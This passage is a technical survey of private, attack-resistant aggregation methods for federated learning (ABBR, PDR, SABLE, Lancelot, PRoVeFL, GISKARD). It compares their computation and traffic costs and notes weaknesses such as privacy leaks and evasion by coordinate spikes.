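Computing distances takes only additions and multiplications, with some comparisons at the end to choose among the clients, while computing a median takes comparisons in every coordinate. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason earlier private systems used vector-wise rules, although they did not time a private median.

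Computing distances privately also takes a lot of computation. In the single-server system described in *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (2020), the clients share their updates among themselves and calculate the distances. Each client's work grows with dn², so a phone would do about as much work as a server running Krum on unencrypted updates. The server also learns all the distances.

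### ABBR: filtering in a random projection

Zhang and colleagues started from a private version of FLAME, the defence that clusters whole updates. One round with 32 clients and ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, took 14,840 seconds, or roughly four hours. Setup took 10,653 seconds of this. In this phase the servers prepare random numbers that don't depend on the updates, so they can do it in advance. The remaining 4,187 seconds of work has to wait for the clients' updates.

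The 32 clients form 496 pairs, so the distances alone take about 5.5 billion multiplications. The servers exchanged about 17,000 GB, or roughly 3 KB per multiplication.

A real system might take even longer, since the two servers ran on one machine. The paper gives the link speed between them as 812 megabits per second. At that speed, 17,000 GB would take almost a day even with both directions fully used, so the actual link must have been faster.

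Their framework, ABBR, shortens the updates before calculating distances. Both servers generate the same random signs from a shared seed. To get one new coordinate, they add up all d values of an update, each with a random plus or minus sign, and they repeat this with fresh signs until they have k new coordinates. This takes only additions and subtractions, so the servers don't need to communicate. The required number of new coordinates is

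k ≥ (4 + 2η)/(ε² − ε³) × ln n.

Here ε is the largest acceptable relative error in a squared distance, and a higher η makes errors above ε less likely. For n = 32, ε = 0.5 and η = 1, the formula gives 6/0.125 × 3.47, or about 167 dimensions. The result doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so 167 dimensions would also be enough for a model with billions of them.

With an error of 50%, one update could be three times as far away as another in squared distance and still appear equally close. Zhang and colleagues therefore set ε to 0.1 in their tests and used 2,332 dimensions for 32 clients. The servers use the short vectors only to decide which clients to keep, and then average the full updates.

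| Private FLAME, ResNet-18, 32 clients | Original | ABBR |
|---|---|---|
| Setup time | 10,653 s | 126 s |
| Time after updates arrive | 4,187 s | 7 s |
| Setup traffic | 17,039 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Traffic after updates arrive | 178 GB | 0.2 GB |

Traffic fell by a factor of about 4,600, close to the ratio between 11 million and 2,332. Total time fell by a factor of only 112, probably because the projection itself takes time. Each parameter of each client enters 2,332 sums, for a total of about 800 billion additions.

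Because projection errors may let a malicious update through, ABBR also clips the updates it accepts. The servers estimate the length of every client's update and find the median and minimum lengths. If an accepted update is longer than the median, they shorten it to the minimum. For example, if the lengths are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 and the filter wrongly accepts the last update, the servers shorten it from 9 to 2.

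Attackers can exploit this step because it takes the minimum over all clients, including rejected ones. A single client that sends a near-zero update can therefore shrink nearly half of the updates to near zero. Neither of the two attacks that Zhang and colleagues designed against ABBR uses this method.

ABBR's robustness tests were run without encryption to save time, and two of the ten clients in each round were usually malicious. ABBR's versions of Multi-Krum and FLAME resisted the attacks about as well as the originals. The largest loss came without an attack, when FLAME's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.9% to 75.4%. Increasing the number of dimensions from 1,599 to 3,084 raised it to 76.9%.

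The modified version of FoolsGold reduced one backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 5%. Both versions accepted all the malicious updates, so the improvement came from clipping, which the original lacked.

None of the attacks concentrated on a single coordinate. Distances between updates can miss such a spike, and a projection that preserves those distances can miss it too. In the earlier example with a million parameters and σ = 0.01, a spike of 10 could pass Krum's test. The projection adds or subtracts 10 in each new coordinate, where honest updates have a standard deviation of σ√d, which is also 10. The spike therefore shrinks from 1,000 standard deviations in one coordinate to one standard deviation in each new coordinate. Clipping doesn't help, because the malicious update's norm is no larger than an honest one's.

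### PDR: projection without encryption

Zuo and colleagues use the same idea to save computing time on a server that can read the updates. Their method, PDR, projects the updates to short vectors, runs a vector-wise rule on them to obtain one weight per client, and applies these weights to the full updates. With 50 clients and 4,096 dimensions, the time for Krum fell from 8 or 9 seconds to between 0.07 and 0.24 seconds.

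PDR reportedly reduces Krum's work from the order of dn² to dn + kn², but the dn term omits a large factor. One in eight entries of PDR's projection matrix is non-zero, so each parameter enters about 512 sums per client, or 25,600 for all 50 clients. Calculating the 1,225 distances directly takes only 1,225 multiplications per parameter.

The speed-up must therefore come from how the calculation runs on the hardware. Zuo and colleagues point out that the projection is a single matrix multiplication, which modern processors do very efficiently. But a server can also get all the distances from one matrix multiplication, by computing the dot product of every pair of updates. This takes about a tenth as many operations as the projection. Projecting first makes sense for ABBR, where additions add almost no overhead but multiplications do. Without encryption, a better implementation of Krum might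 give the same speed-up.

PDR's theorem also requires many more dimensions than ABBR's formula. For n = 32 clients, ε = 0.5 and a 1% risk of failure, it requires about 3,070 instead of 167, and the number grows with n instead of ln n. But its guarantee covers the length of every possible combination of updates, whereas ABBR's formula covers the distance between one pair at a time.

On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, PDR changed the geometric median's accuracy by less than one percentage point wherever training converged, but Bulyan lost about five to seven points when 30% of clients were malicious. PDR gives each client a single weight for its whole update, so it can't reproduce Bulyan's coordinate-wise second stage, which stops a spike.

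The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean can't use either method. Zuo and colleagues explain that a random projection mixes all the coordinates, which destroys the information these rules need.

### Private medians and trimmed means

Choffrut and colleagues chose a dimension-wise rule for their private system, SABLE, because it runs efficiently on encrypted updates. SABLE uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. One ciphertext can hold many coordinates, so a single operation processes all of them. Different processor cores can work on different ciphertexts independently.

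The results of comparisons stay encrypted, so the server can't use them to select the next comparison, as ordinary sorting algorithms do. SABLE compares every pair of values in a coordinate and counts how many are smaller than each one. This gives each value an encrypted rank, and the server adds up the values whose ranks fall in the middle. This takes on the order of dn² comparisons, which removes the usual advantage over pairwise distances.

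With nine clients and 712,854 parameters, one encrypted aggregation took 125 minutes on one core and about two minutes on 64. The CIFAR-10 test needed 2,000 rounds, which would take almost three days on 64 cores. To make this feasible, clients rounded each value to 4 bits, or 16 levels. Accuracy under attack still matched that of the same rule without encryption. But the clients hold the decryption key, so the privacy guarantee fails if a malicious client gives it to the server.

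*Lancelot* (2024) runs Krum and Multi-Krum on encrypted updates without encrypted comparisons. A separate key centre decrypts only the distances, ranks the clients and returns an encrypted mask, which the server uses to select updates.

For a comparison of both families within one system, Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVeFL*, split encrypted updates over several servers. Clients multiply all their values by a common secret number r. The servers subtract one client's encrypted values from another's and jointly decrypt the result, r(xᵢ − xⱼ). If r is positive, the sign shows which value is larger, so the servers can sort without an expensive encrypted comparison. For Krum, they decrypt squared differences instead. With two servers and 100,000 parameters, the traffic was:

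| Clients | Krum | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 GB | 0.06 GB |
| 50 | 3.2 GB | 0.8 GB |
| 100 | 13.0 GB | 2.3 GB |
| 200 | 26.2 GB | 5.9 GB |

Here the dimension-wise rule uses fewer resources, and its advantage should grow with the number of clients. For n clients, the paper's sorting method takes on the order of n log² n comparisons per coordinate, while Krum needs the distances between all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of clients. The traffic reported for Krum at 200 clients may even be too low, because it is only double the figure for 100 clients, while the number of pairs roughly quadruples.

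The saving weakens privacy because r is the same for every value, so the servers learn the differences they decrypt, up to one common factor. The paper's privacy proof does not cover this leak because it is based on each masked difference separately.

GISKARD, a protocol by Touat and colleagues, finds a median without comparing two clients' values. Each client receives a public number and votes 1 if its own value is no larger, or 0 otherwise. The protocol reveals only the total, with random noise added for privacy. If more than half vote 1, the median is at or below that number, and the next public number splits the remaining range in half.

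Suppose the values are 0.9, 1, 1, 1.1 and 9, and the range is 0 to 10. Ignoring the noise, the total number of values below the threshold is four for 5, 2.5 and 1.25, zero for 0.625, and one for 0.9375. After these five questions, the median must lie between 0.9375 and 1.25. The malicious 9 has counted as only one vote each time. A 2010 protocol described in the survey *Federated Analytics* (2023) also used binary search, but it needed a connection between every pair of participants.

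GISKARD has no central server. Small committees add up the votes and pass the totals up a tree, and the protocol tolerates fewer than a quarter of participants being malicious. With 10% malicious, the busiest participant handles 392 GB of traffic in a network of 1,000 and about 2 TB in a network of a million. Traffic grows slowly with network size, but Touat and colleagues give these figures for finding the median of one number per participant, using ten questions. By their formula, traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so even a tiny neural network would be impractical.

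The same voting might be practical with two central servers like ABBR's, though Touat and colleagues did not test such a setup. Adding up shared votes needs no communication, and checking that a vote is 0 or 1 takes one multiplication. With 32 clients and ten questions, this requires 320 multiplications per coordinate, compared with 496 for pairwise distances, and the number grows with the number of clients n rather than with n². For ResNet-18, voting could still take hours per round if each multiplication takes as long as in private FLAME, and random projection could not shorten it.
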